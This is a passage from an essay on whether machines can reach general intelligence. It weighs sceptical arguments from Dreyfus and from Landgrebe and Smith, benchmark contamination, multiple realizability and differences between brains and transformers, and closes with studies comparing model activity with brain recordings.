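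They could answer that people cope with new situations because they are complex systems themselves, whereas a trained model stays fixed. This is a reasonable criticism of models whose weights don't change in use, and a reason to build machines that keep learning, but it doesn't show that such machines are impossible.

Rapaport finds another gap in the claim that no mathematical model fits a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith's book reviews only the known types of model, and he argues that it would also have to show that nobody will discover another. He doubts that the survey covers even existing mathematics, because it lists only three kinds of logic that a computer can handle and he names three more. He also points out that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite describes complex systems as algorithmic.

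Landgrebe and Smith reject high benchmark scores as evidence that machines are becoming general. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. SWE-bench Pro was designed to make solutions less likely to appear in training data. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released, while similar models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

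Memorised solutions do make a score less informative about unfamiliar work. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, so leaks explain only part of the gap. Their criticism applies much less to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize scored Astra on unpublished games. But those games have fixed rules, so they can't show how a machine would cope with the open-ended changes Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

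### Bodies and a shared world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument from the body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). It can be put like this:

1. People know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs and live among other people.
2. Nobody can write all of this know-how down as facts and rules.
3. A computer has only facts and rules to work with.
4. Therefore a computer can't have general intelligence.

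People can tell what is relevant without consulting a list. A diner, for example, notices smoke but not the number of ceiling tiles. A program that had to check every fact would never finish. AI researchers met a similar difficulty in the frame problem, which concerns how to work out what an action changes without checking everything it doesn't change. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thinking requires solving this problem, which is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. A machine could therefore use shortcuts that usually work, as people presumably do.

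Dreyfus's claim that computers have only facts and rules fairly described the programs of his time, such as the General Problem Solver. It doesn't fit neural networks, whose abilities come from learned weights rather than written rules. Dreyfus recognised this, but in 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would still require human-like needs and a human-like body to generalise as people do. That may be true, but a machine might generalise well in some other way.

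Later critics have applied the argument to LLMs. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because nothing connects its words to the world. LeCun argues that such systems lack models of how the world works. Guerzhoy reads this mainly as a claim about whether text is enough to teach a network such a model, since a large enough network could represent one. Bender and Koller's argument goes further. It holds that text can't provide meaning even in principle, so a model's good performance won't change the mind of anyone who accepts it.

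Astra's results in mathematics and new games make it hard to believe that abstract intelligence requires a machine to have its own body. If it did, a language model should be poor at unfamiliar reasoning. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the model's understanding comes from the people who wrote its training text, all of whom had bodies. It probably does, but then a machine can get much of what a body provides secondhand. Someone blind from birth can likewise learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, although they also have a body and other senses to help them.

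Dreyfus's argument is stronger for physical skills. People don't learn to ride a bicycle by reading about it, and robots are still far behind language models. A factory robot that sorts car parts has one such skill, whereas a cook or a plumber needs hundreds, in places that aren't set up for robots. But robots have bodies, so the argument gives no reason to think they could never learn those skills. They don't have hunger, a childhood or anything to lose. Engineers could test whether this matters by comparing robots that have some equivalent of needs with robots that don't.

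### What each argument would rule out

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert. A critic may think that human-level language is impossible to compute, would take too long to compute, is impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, is beyond what a language model can represent, or isn't a matter of computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learning, even when they sound broader. This seems true of Landgrebe and Smith's argument from non-ergodic data, which they direct against any computer program but which mainly concerns models trained on past data.

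| Argument | What it would rule out if it worked | What it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorems (Lucas and Penrose) | Any digital computer that equals a human mathematician | A machine that uses physics no computer can reproduce, or a general computer that misses some mathematical truths |
| Ingenia theorem (van Rooij and colleagues) | Any machine that learns human-like behaviour from samples in a realistic time, whatever the method | A general machine that doesn't imitate people |
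| Non-ergodic data (Landgrebe and Smith) | Any computer program, as they present it; guarantees for models trained on past data, as far as their statistics go | Machines that keep learning, and trained models that generalise well without a guarantee |
| The body and a shared world (Dreyfus) | Present methods that train a system mainly on text | Robots that learn through their own bodies and among people |

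## Whether general intelligence has to be built like a brain

Dreyfus thought that a machine would need a human-like body and human-like needs to generalise as people do. Many people similarly suspect that a machine can't be generally intelligent unless it works as a brain does. Whether that is plausible depends on the way in which the machine would have to resemble the brain.

### Levels of resemblance

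The neuroscientist David Marr held that researchers need to describe a system that processes information at several nearly independent levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four. He later settled on three, which are what the system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that carries out the procedure. Outward behaviour, including speed and mistakes, is worth adding to the list. Three ways of working out 47 + 38 show how these can come apart:

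| | By hand | On an abacus | On a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is computed | The sum, 85 | The sum, 85 | The sum, 85 |
| Procedure | Decimal columns from right to left, carrying 1 | Add 30, then add 8 by taking away 2 and adding 10 | Binary: 101111 + 100110 = 1010101 |
| Hardware | A brain, pencil and paper | A brain, fingers and beads | Transistors |
| Behaviour | Takes seconds; forgetting to carry gives 75 | Takes an expert about a second; a bead in the wrong column can put the answer out by 90 | Takes about a billionth of a second; with only eight bits, 200 + 100 gives 44 |

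A programmer could also make the chip add in decimal columns from right to left. It would then use the same procedure as a schoolchild, but its hardware would still be quite different from a brain.

A machine with general intelligence as broad as a human's would, by definition, have to compute many of the things people compute. The disagreement is about whether it would have to use procedures or hardware like the brain's.

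### Multiple realizability

Multiple realizability is the thesis that physically different systems can produce the same mental capacity. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced it in 1967, in a paper reprinted as Putnam (1975), *The nature of mental states*. He used it to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. If pain were a brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share some physical and chemical state whenever they were in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. Because the theory was supposed to cover every mental state, a single counterexample would refute it. For instance, hunger might have a different physical basis in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that somebody could find such a case.

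He proposed that pain is a functional state, meaning that a state is pain because of its role in the whole organism. To state this precisely, he imagined a table that lists an organism's possible internal states and inputs. For each combination, the table gives the probability of every next state and action. A creature made of silicon could fit the same table as one made of nerve cells.

One reply, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number differs from week to week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives temperature as a scientific parallel. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum, which has no molecules, can also have a temperature. With this reply, Lewis may rescue the theory that pain is a brain state, but he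 accepts that different hardware can do the same job, which is what matters for AI.

Other critics doubt that nature contains many real cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which researchers redirected visual signals in ferrets to the brain area that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, which seemed to show that different tissue can support vision. But they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of visual cortex's anatomical features. The experiment may therefore show that good vision needs a particular kind of wiring, whichever piece of cortex supplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another argument: neuroscientists routinely study other animals to learn about people, which would hardly work if every species used its own mechanisms.

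Computers are clearer examples than ferrets because they do arithmetic, play chess and translate French, as people do, but have no nerve cells. Putnam's thesis is also easier to defend for general intelligence than for pain. Someone can reasonably doubt that a silicon system feels pain even if it fits the right table, but a system that can learn and do a very wide range of tasks has general intelligence by definition.

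His argument leaves less freedom in how to build a mind than it first appears to. On his theory, all creatures in pain share a functional organisation, which is closer to Marr's level of procedure than to hardware. A general machine might therefore need to be organised much like a brain, even without nerve cells.

### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed exploring a range of designs and the abilities that go with them, instead of searching for one dividing line between things with minds and things without. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Ball (2022) in *The Book of Minds*. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) says this space includes extraterrestrial minds, biological minds that could have evolved but never did, and every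 kind of AI that people might build.

On the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the space of possible minds as a sphere in which all of humanity fits into "a tiny little dot". He argues that members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ very much. Suppose a complex mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population had each one. If people inherited the genes independently, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would have all ten. Such an ability can evolve only if nearly everybody has nearly all the genes for it, so people end up with the same basic design. Yudkowsky treats "AI" as a term for all the possible minds outside the dot, not for one kind of design.

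*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. The proof doesn't show how varied minds are, because a programmer can turn one program into infinitely many that all think in the same way by storing a different useless number in each copy.

Yudkowsky's picture has a related weakness. It gives a good reason not to assume an AI will resemble us, but doesn't show how many of the designs outside the dot would work or which ones engineers are likely to find. The designs that get built could still be similar, just as most airliners look alike even though metal can be arranged in many other ways, nearly all of which can't fly.

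Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of niches, which are sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. Because biological diversity shows that many architectures can succeed in different ways, he didn't expect any single one to be right. He expected each design to suit some niches better than others. The niche for an AGI is fairly specific, because people want it to do human tasks in the world humans live in. That narrows the range of suitable designs, though nobody knows by how much.

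### Why different designs might converge

Marr thought that the problem a system has to solve generally determines what it computes, while the available hardware determines the mechanisms. The procedure it uses depends on both. If he was right, brains and general machines should be most alike in what they compute and least alike in their hardware.

The evolution of eyes offers some evidence on whether intelligence has to be built like a brain. Putnam acknowledged that octopuses and mammals had evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, and that pain might likewise have the same physical basis everywhere. Both eyes use a lens to focus an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells, because optics allows only a few good ways to form an image. But the nerve fibres in a mammal's eye run in front of these cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres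 run behind the cells, so it has no blind spot.

New Caledonian crows make tools without a six-layered cortex like ours, so that much intelligence doesn't require one. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, but their brains look more alike at a finer scale. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls and found a grid-like arrangement similar to the circuits of mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals may have inherited this arrangement from their common ancestor. But in 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that matching sensory circuits in chicks and mice develop in different brain regions and at different times, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

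The octopus nervous system differs from ours even more. More than half of its roughly 500 million nerve cells are in the arms, yet octopuses can solve problems such as opening a jar.

These animals all inherited nerve cells from the same distant ancestor, so they can't show whether a mind needs nerve cells. The eye is also weak evidence about reasoning, because physics leaves few ways to form a sharp image, while there may be many ways to do a reasoning task such as planning a lawsuit.

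### Why equal performance does not show an equal mechanism

A machine that did everything as well as a person wouldn't necessarily work as a person does. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, explains why. (Guest and van Rooij also worked on the Ingenia theorem.) Its main example is a series of computers that the Soviet Union and its allies built to run software written for IBM's System/360. The first appeared in 1971, about six years after IBM's machines reached the market. The computers ran the same programs as IBM's, but their internal machinery often differed. One model, the ES-1040, combined features for handling memory and queuing instructions that no single IBM model had together.

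They contrast this with European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain. A potter can measure a substance's whiteness, translucency and other properties, and each match with porcelain makes it more likely that the recipe is right. Computers can't be checked this way. Two laptops of the same model can show unrelated pictures, while a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with different hardware, can play the same video. Guest and colleagues conclude that correlations are "utterly misleading" for anyone who thinks the mind is a kind of computer. They accuse many neuroscientists of holding that view but still treating each match between a model and the mind as evidence that the model is right.

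Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, point out that for any neural network, many other sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. A layer of 100 units can be rearranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ such ways. A researcher who compared two of these networks unit by unit would find hardly any resemblance, even though they do the same thing.

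Guest and colleagues are right that equal performance doesn't prove that two systems use the same mechanism, but "utterly misleading" goes too far. Someone who gives 75 for 47 + 38 has probably forgotten to carry, which is evidence that they were adding in columns. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first theory of how people see depth because its procedure didn't fit how human vision performs in experiments. Detailed evidence like this can count against a procedure, and a procedure that survives many tests becomes more credible. Researchers can also compare activity inside models and brains, although they disagree about how much those comparisons show.

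They also think that anyone who cares about structural similarity should be troubled that neural networks run on conventional computers. That is a problem only for claims about hardware, since different hardware can carry out the same procedure. For example, a chip that adds in decimal columns uses the same procedure as a schoolchild.

### Units, connections and feedback

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. One contains ordinary units of the kind that add up weighted inputs. The other uses attention, which lets the network draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. It calculates a score for each of those tokens and turns the scores into shares:

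share of token *i* = *e*^(score of *i*) / Σ *e*^(score)

The network then averages the information stored for those tokens, weighted by their shares. Suppose the network is processing "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and "trophy" gets a score of 2, "suitcase" gets 1 and the other words don't count. The shares are 73 and 27 per cent, so most of the information comes from "trophy".

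Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, but Meta described Llama 3.1 in detail in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion weights and about 6.7 million ordinary units. A 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted cell nuclei in samples of dissolved brain tissue and estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. These cells have between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections, so the brain has at least about 250 times as many connections as Llama has weights.

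An artificial unit is much simpler than a nerve cell, though, and a weight differs from a biological connection. Kriegeskorte and Golan explain that a nerve cell converts many incoming signals into a stream of spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that either occur or don't. An artificial unit outputs a single number that can take any value in a range. A nerve cell also has the same chemical effect at all its connections, whereas a unit can have positive weights to some of its neighbours and negative weights to others. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to copy a detailed simulation of one nerve cell from rat cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers to do it well.

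Brains are also full of loops, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. A transformer has no such loops while it processes a token, since information passes through the layers only once. Kriegeskorte and Golan explain that a network with loops can be unfolded into one without them by giving each time step its own copy of the network. If a loop runs five times, the unfolded version needs five copies with identical weights. In principle, a network can therefore do without loops for any fixed number of steps, but loops let a brain reuse a limited number of cells.

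LLMs get some of the same benefit because each token they produce becomes part of the next input. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore runs its layers 1,000 times.

### Backpropagation and local learning

Changing each weight a little to see whether the error falls would be hopelessly slow. For Llama, a single round of adjustments would mean running the network 405 billion times. Backpropagation gets the same information from one pass forwards and one pass backwards. It starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much each unit contributed. As Kriegeskorte and Golan explain, the effect of a weight on the error is the product of the activity of the unit that sends the signal and the influence of the unit that receives it. The change in the weight is therefore

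Δ*w* = −*η* · *x* · *δ*

where *η* is the step size, *x* is the sender's activity and *δ* is how fast the error rises as the receiver's total rises. The simplest learning rule proposed for brains, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, looks very similar:

Δ*w* = *η* · *x* · *y*

Here *y* is the receiver's activity. Suppose *η* is 0.01, *x* is 2, *y* is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.3. Hebb's rule then raises the weight by 0.008, while backpropagation lowers it by 0.006.

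Hebb's rule is local, meaning that it uses only information available where the two cells meet. In backpropagation, *δ* depends on an error that may be a hundred layers away and on all the weights in between. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real nerve cells have no obvious way to send that information back along the same connections.

The gap may be smaller than Crick thought. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even if the error signals travel back through fixed random weights, which would be easier for a brain to arrange. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that such methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a harder set of pictures. Nobody yet knows whether the brain does something close to backpropagation by other means or learns in a different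 way.

### Language, energy and memory

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama's training text therefore contained more than 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered.

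The comparison is somewhat unfair because children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they start with a brain that evolution has prepared. Llama also learns eight languages and subjects such as tax law and organic chemistry, which children don't learn from their 100 million words. In the 2023 competition, the best small models beat a model trained on trillions of words on some tests of grammar and comprehension, which suggests that much of the extra text goes towards knowledge rather than grammar. Even so, people learn from far less language, so there must be a method that needs less of it than the one developers use.

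The difference in energy is also large. Meta reported using about 30.8 million hours of chip time to train the largest Llama 3.1, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each, for a total of up to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours before cooling. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, roughly 6,000 times less. But millions of people can use copies of a model trained once, whereas every person has to grow up separately. Answering a question takes much less energy than training. Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about one minute. He didn't explain how OpenAI had measured this, and tasks that need hours of reasoning use far more.

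The designs differ most in memory. A transformer keeps what it learned in training in its weights, which normally stay fixed in use. It keeps the current text separately and exactly. Llama 3.1 needs about half a megabyte of working data for each token of that text, or 66 gigabytes for the longest text it accepts. In a brain, experience changes the connections between neurons, so learning something and using it are not sharply separate.

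People sometimes compare LLMs to the patient Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but formed almost no new lasting memories of events. He still got better each day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised. Unlike him, a model with fixed weights can't improve with practice from one day to the next.

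### What AI took from neuroscience

The clearest case of borrowing from the brain is in vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to such an edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on these two types of cell. Yann LeCun and others later used backpropagation to train similar designs, called convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small detector all over a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of it.

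Replay is a more mixed case. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that groups of cells that had been active together while rats explored were active together again when the rats slept. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, and its developers called this mechanism biologically inspired. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used the technique in 1992, two years before the rat study, to learn more from each experience.

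Attention, the component that gives transformers much of their power, owes very little to neuroscience and mainly shares a name with the psychological process. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio developed an early version in 2014 for machine translation. Bahdanau has said that he was thinking of translation exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He was therefore drawing on human behaviour, not on anything known about nerve cells.

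### Brain-based designs and the bitter lesson

The main reason to copy the brain is that it achieves general intelligence with little power and modest amounts of data. In 2017, Hassabis and three colleagues argued that neuroscience can suggest new methods and support existing ones, because finding a method in the brain shows that it can be part of a generally intelligent system.

Some engineers copy the brain's hardware. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial nerve cells that communicate by spikes, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. Scaling it up to the human brain's 86 billion nerve cells would take about 194 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times what a brain uses, so spikes alone evidently don't account for the brain's efficiency.

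Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known case that general intelligence doesn't have to be built like a brain. Sutton observed that expert knowledge helped at first, but general methods eventually overtook it as computing got cheaper. This happened in chess, where massive search beat programs built around human strategy, and again in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover those contents. Search and learning were the two methods he thought could grow without limit.

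Sutton's lesson is an argument against programming in rules about how people seem to think. It does not rule out everything taken from the brain, though it is sometimes read that way. A learning rule copied from nerve cells would be a method of discovery, so by his standard it would be worth having if it kept improving with more computing power.

Vision is a good test of how far his lesson applies. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied transformers, which lack most of the built-in structure of convolutional networks, to pictures. The convolutional networks did better when both kinds learned from 1.3 million pictures, but the transformers overtook them with about 300 million. The structure inspired by cats' brains helped when examples were scarce, but enough data made up for its absence. Developers have plenty of pictures and text, so they can often do without such help.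 Recordings of robots repairing boilers are much scarcer, and there a better starting point could still help a lot.

### Which features have proved dispensable

If a machine has an ability but lacks some feature of the brain, the ability doesn't require that feature. Failure is harder to interpret, because machines that lack both the feature and the ability might lack the ability for some other reason.

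| Feature of the brain | What machines have done without it | Where it might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells and spikes | Hold conversations, write software, prove theorems | Running on very little power |
| Local learning rules | Learn all of these skills | Learning cheaply while in use |
| Loops inside the network | Reason in many steps by writing the steps down | Long reasoning without written steps |
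| A visual system wired like a mammal's | Recognise objects, given enough pictures | Learning from few pictures |
| Lasting change from experience | Learn unfamiliar games within one session | Jobs that take months to learn |

The last row is the most contested. Many researchers think a general machine will need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what it already knows. Sutton is among them. He objects to building human knowledge into machines, but he wants them to learn throughout their lives as animals do.

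Simply continuing to train a network doesn't work well. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on one set of addition facts and then on a second, and found that it quickly forgot the first. Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. It got 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers.

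Their remedy was to keep resetting a few of the least-used units to random values, which preserved the network's ability to learn. Resetting units doesn't prevent forgetting, which brains may reduce by replaying experiences during sleep. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with new ones, but they then have to store the old examples and train on them again. If notes and searchable records prove good enough for an AI to learn a trade, it won't need lasting changes to its network for that either.

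## Whether AI models represent the world as brains do

Artificial networks and brains have different parts and may learn in different ways, but they could still encode the same things in similar ways. A representation is the pattern of activity that a brain or network uses to encode an input or a concept. Representations are hard to compare because a brain scan might give readings at 50,000 places while a layer of a model has 4,096 units, and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which place, if any does. Researchers have two main methods for comparing them, and both produce a brain similarity score, a number for how well a model's internal activity predicts or matches recorded brain activity. Papers usually call this "brain alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

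### Encoding models

An encoding model is a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to the activity of nerve cells. Encoding models were the method in 22 of them. The procedure has four steps:

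1. Give a person and an AI model the same sentences or pictures.
2. For each one, record the activity of the units in one layer of the model (*x*₁ to *x*ₙ) and the response *y* at one place in the brain.
3. Using most of the data, find the weights for which *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b* comes closest to *y*.
4. Keep those weights fixed, predict the responses to the remaining sentences or pictures, and calculate the correlation *r* between the predictions and the recordings.

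The last step is essential because, with 1,000 units and only 300 sentences, a researcher can always find weights that reproduce the recordings perfectly, even if the units contain random noise. Such weights would fail on new sentences.

Squaring *r* gives roughly the share of the variation that the model accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 means about half and 0.3 means 9 per cent. Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model wouldn't reach 1. Some researchers therefore divide the score by an estimate of the highest score the noise allows.

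A weighted sum can't do much computing of its own, so if it predicts brain activity well, the relevant information must already be in the model in an easily readable form. But the sum can also give most of the model's units little or no weight. If ten units out of 4,096 track sentence length, and so does some area of the brain, the score for that area can be high whatever the other 4,086 units do.

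### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require fitting any weights. The researcher measures how different the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli are, first in the brain and then in the model, and compares the two sets of distances. Here are some invented distances for pictures of a dog, a cat and a car:

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
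|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dog and car | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The brain and the models use different scales, so researchers often compare only the order of the distances. For *m* pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a pair's rank in the brain and its rank in the model. Model A puts the three pairs in the same order as the brain, so every *d* is 0 and *ρ* is 1. Model B swaps the two smallest distances. Its values of *d* are 1, −1 and 0, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

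Three stimuli are far too few for a real study, because the three distances between them can be ranked in only six orders. A model with random distances would match the brain's ranking perfectly one time in six. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 pairs, so a chance match is much less likely.

The choice of stimuli can also produce a misleading match. Suppose every animal in the pictures stands on grass and every car on tarmac. A model that measured only how green each picture was would represent the dog as similar to the cat and different from the car, so it could match a brain that recognises animals. Encoding models have the same weakness.

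### Object recognition and monkey neurons

In 2013 and 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared artificial networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, and a network trained only to classify objects predicted them better than one trained to predict them. This raised the hope that engineers would discover how vision works as a by-product of building better AI. Other researchers later set up Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that tests models on unpublished data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour.

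*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the trend has since reversed. On Brain-Score, models got better at predicting the responses of inferotemporal neurons until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The best models at that level explained about half of the variation in the responses, and the best scores fell as accuracy rose further.

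Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of models from a standard library. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 model designed for phones. Similarity to the brain rose with accuracy and the amount of training data among the less accurate models, but no design choice the researchers examined explained the differences in similarity among the more accurate ones.

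It is more certain that models' similarity to the brain has stopped rising than that it is falling. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf tested more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions, and found that similarity to neurons levelled off as models grew, while similarity to human behaviour kept improving. Either a plateau or a fall in similarity to the brain would count against the idea that better AI will automatically be more brain-like.

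Linsley and colleagues think the more accurate models have learned to use different clues from the ones people use. To test this, they built an online game called ClickMe, in which players teach a virtual student to recognise an object by highlighting the most useful parts of a picture. They compared these human maps with maps of how strongly each pixel affects a network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks did much worse. Accurate networks often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. These can be good clues on ImageNet, since photographs of the same kind of object often have similar backgrounds, but they have little to do with what the object looks like.

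Players may be wrong about which parts of a picture their brains use. But the highlighted parts helped people recognise objects more than merely eye-catching parts did, so the maps probably show some of what people use to recognise objects.

The researchers then used the maps in training, a method they call harmonization. It rewards a network for classifying pictures correctly and for relying on the same parts of each picture as people do. Harmonized networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons better, and their reactions to tiny image changes designed to fool them were more like people's. Because the maps came from human clicks, not brain recordings, this is strong evidence that the parts of a picture a network relies on affect how brain-like it is. It also shows that the recent divergence from brains isn't inevitable, even though training networks only for accuracy no longer makes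 them more brain-like.

### The order in which brains and language models process words

Language models can be compared with brains in the timing of their processing as well as its content. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. The recordings were made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and can follow changes over a small fraction of a second. The researchers gave the same text to 22 language models and, for each of nine layers per model, found the moment after a word when brain activity matched the layer best. They used weighted sums of the brain signals to predict the model's activity, whereas an ordinary encoding model predicts brain activity from the language model.

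Deeper layers matched later brain responses. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. This figure describes the timing of the matches, not how much brain activity the models explained. If the best matches for successive layers came at 300, 310, 320 milliseconds and so on, the correlation would be perfect even if every match were weak.

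Training matters, since untrained models didn't show this order and matched the brain very poorly. The transformer design doesn't seem necessary, because Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which have other designs, gave the same result. Models such as BERT had much lower timing scores. This makes sense because they also read the words after the current one, which a listener hasn't heard yet.

The timing correlation was also higher in larger models and when models had more preceding text. In a family of models that differed only in size, it rose from 0.44, which could easily be chance, with 14 million weights to 0.96 with 12 billion. In another model, it rose from 0.19 with no preceding text to 0.93 with 1,000 words, although most of the gain came from the first 50.

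A shared order is some evidence of shared processing, but many different procedures could produce it. A brain and a language model might both identify words before working out what a sentence means, because the second step depends on the first, yet each might carry out those steps in its own way. Raugel and colleagues accept that brains and models may represent grammar quite differently. They found the same pattern in each of their three participants, but three people are too few to show how much it varies in general.

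### Whether larger language models are more brain-like

Several teams have found that larger language models predict brain activity better. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues reported that prediction improved with the logarithm of a model's size. But larger models also have wider layers, which give the encoding model, the one that maps a language model's activations to brain activity, more numbers to use. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested whether this extra width explains the improvement.

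They started with 25 trained models, whose layers produced between 768 and 9,216 numbers per word. They tested these on two datasets of fMRI recordings and three of reading times, and larger models gave better predictions on three of the five. They then compared each model in another family with an untrained copy that had the same design but random weights. On four of the datasets, the untrained copies also gave better predictions as they got larger, although they had learned nothing about language. A random network still mixes together information about recent words, and a larger one produces more mixtures for the weighted sum to use.

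Lin and colleagues measured the contribution of training by subtracting the untrained copy's correlation from the trained model's. Suppose a small model scores 0.20 and its untrained copy 0.10, while a large model scores 0.25 and its copy 0.22. The large model scores higher, but training added only 0.03 to its score, compared with 0.10 for the small one. The real results were similar. In 14 of 20 comparisons, across five datasets and four network depths, the contribution of training fell significantly as models grew. On three datasets it dropped to zero by the time models reached a few billion weights.

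Subtracting an untrained model's score from a trained model's can miss relevant effects of training, because the two models can get the same score by predicting different parts of the brain recordings. The untrained model might track a word's position in the sentence, for example, while the trained one tracks its meaning. A better test would be whether the trained model can predict what the untrained one leaves unexplained.

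The MEG results are also less open to this objection. Raugel and colleagues compressed every layer to 50 numbers per word and predicted those numbers from the MEG recordings, so wider models didn't supply more predictors. Similarity still rose with model size up to a point, though their 70-billion-weight model did little better than one with 3 billion.

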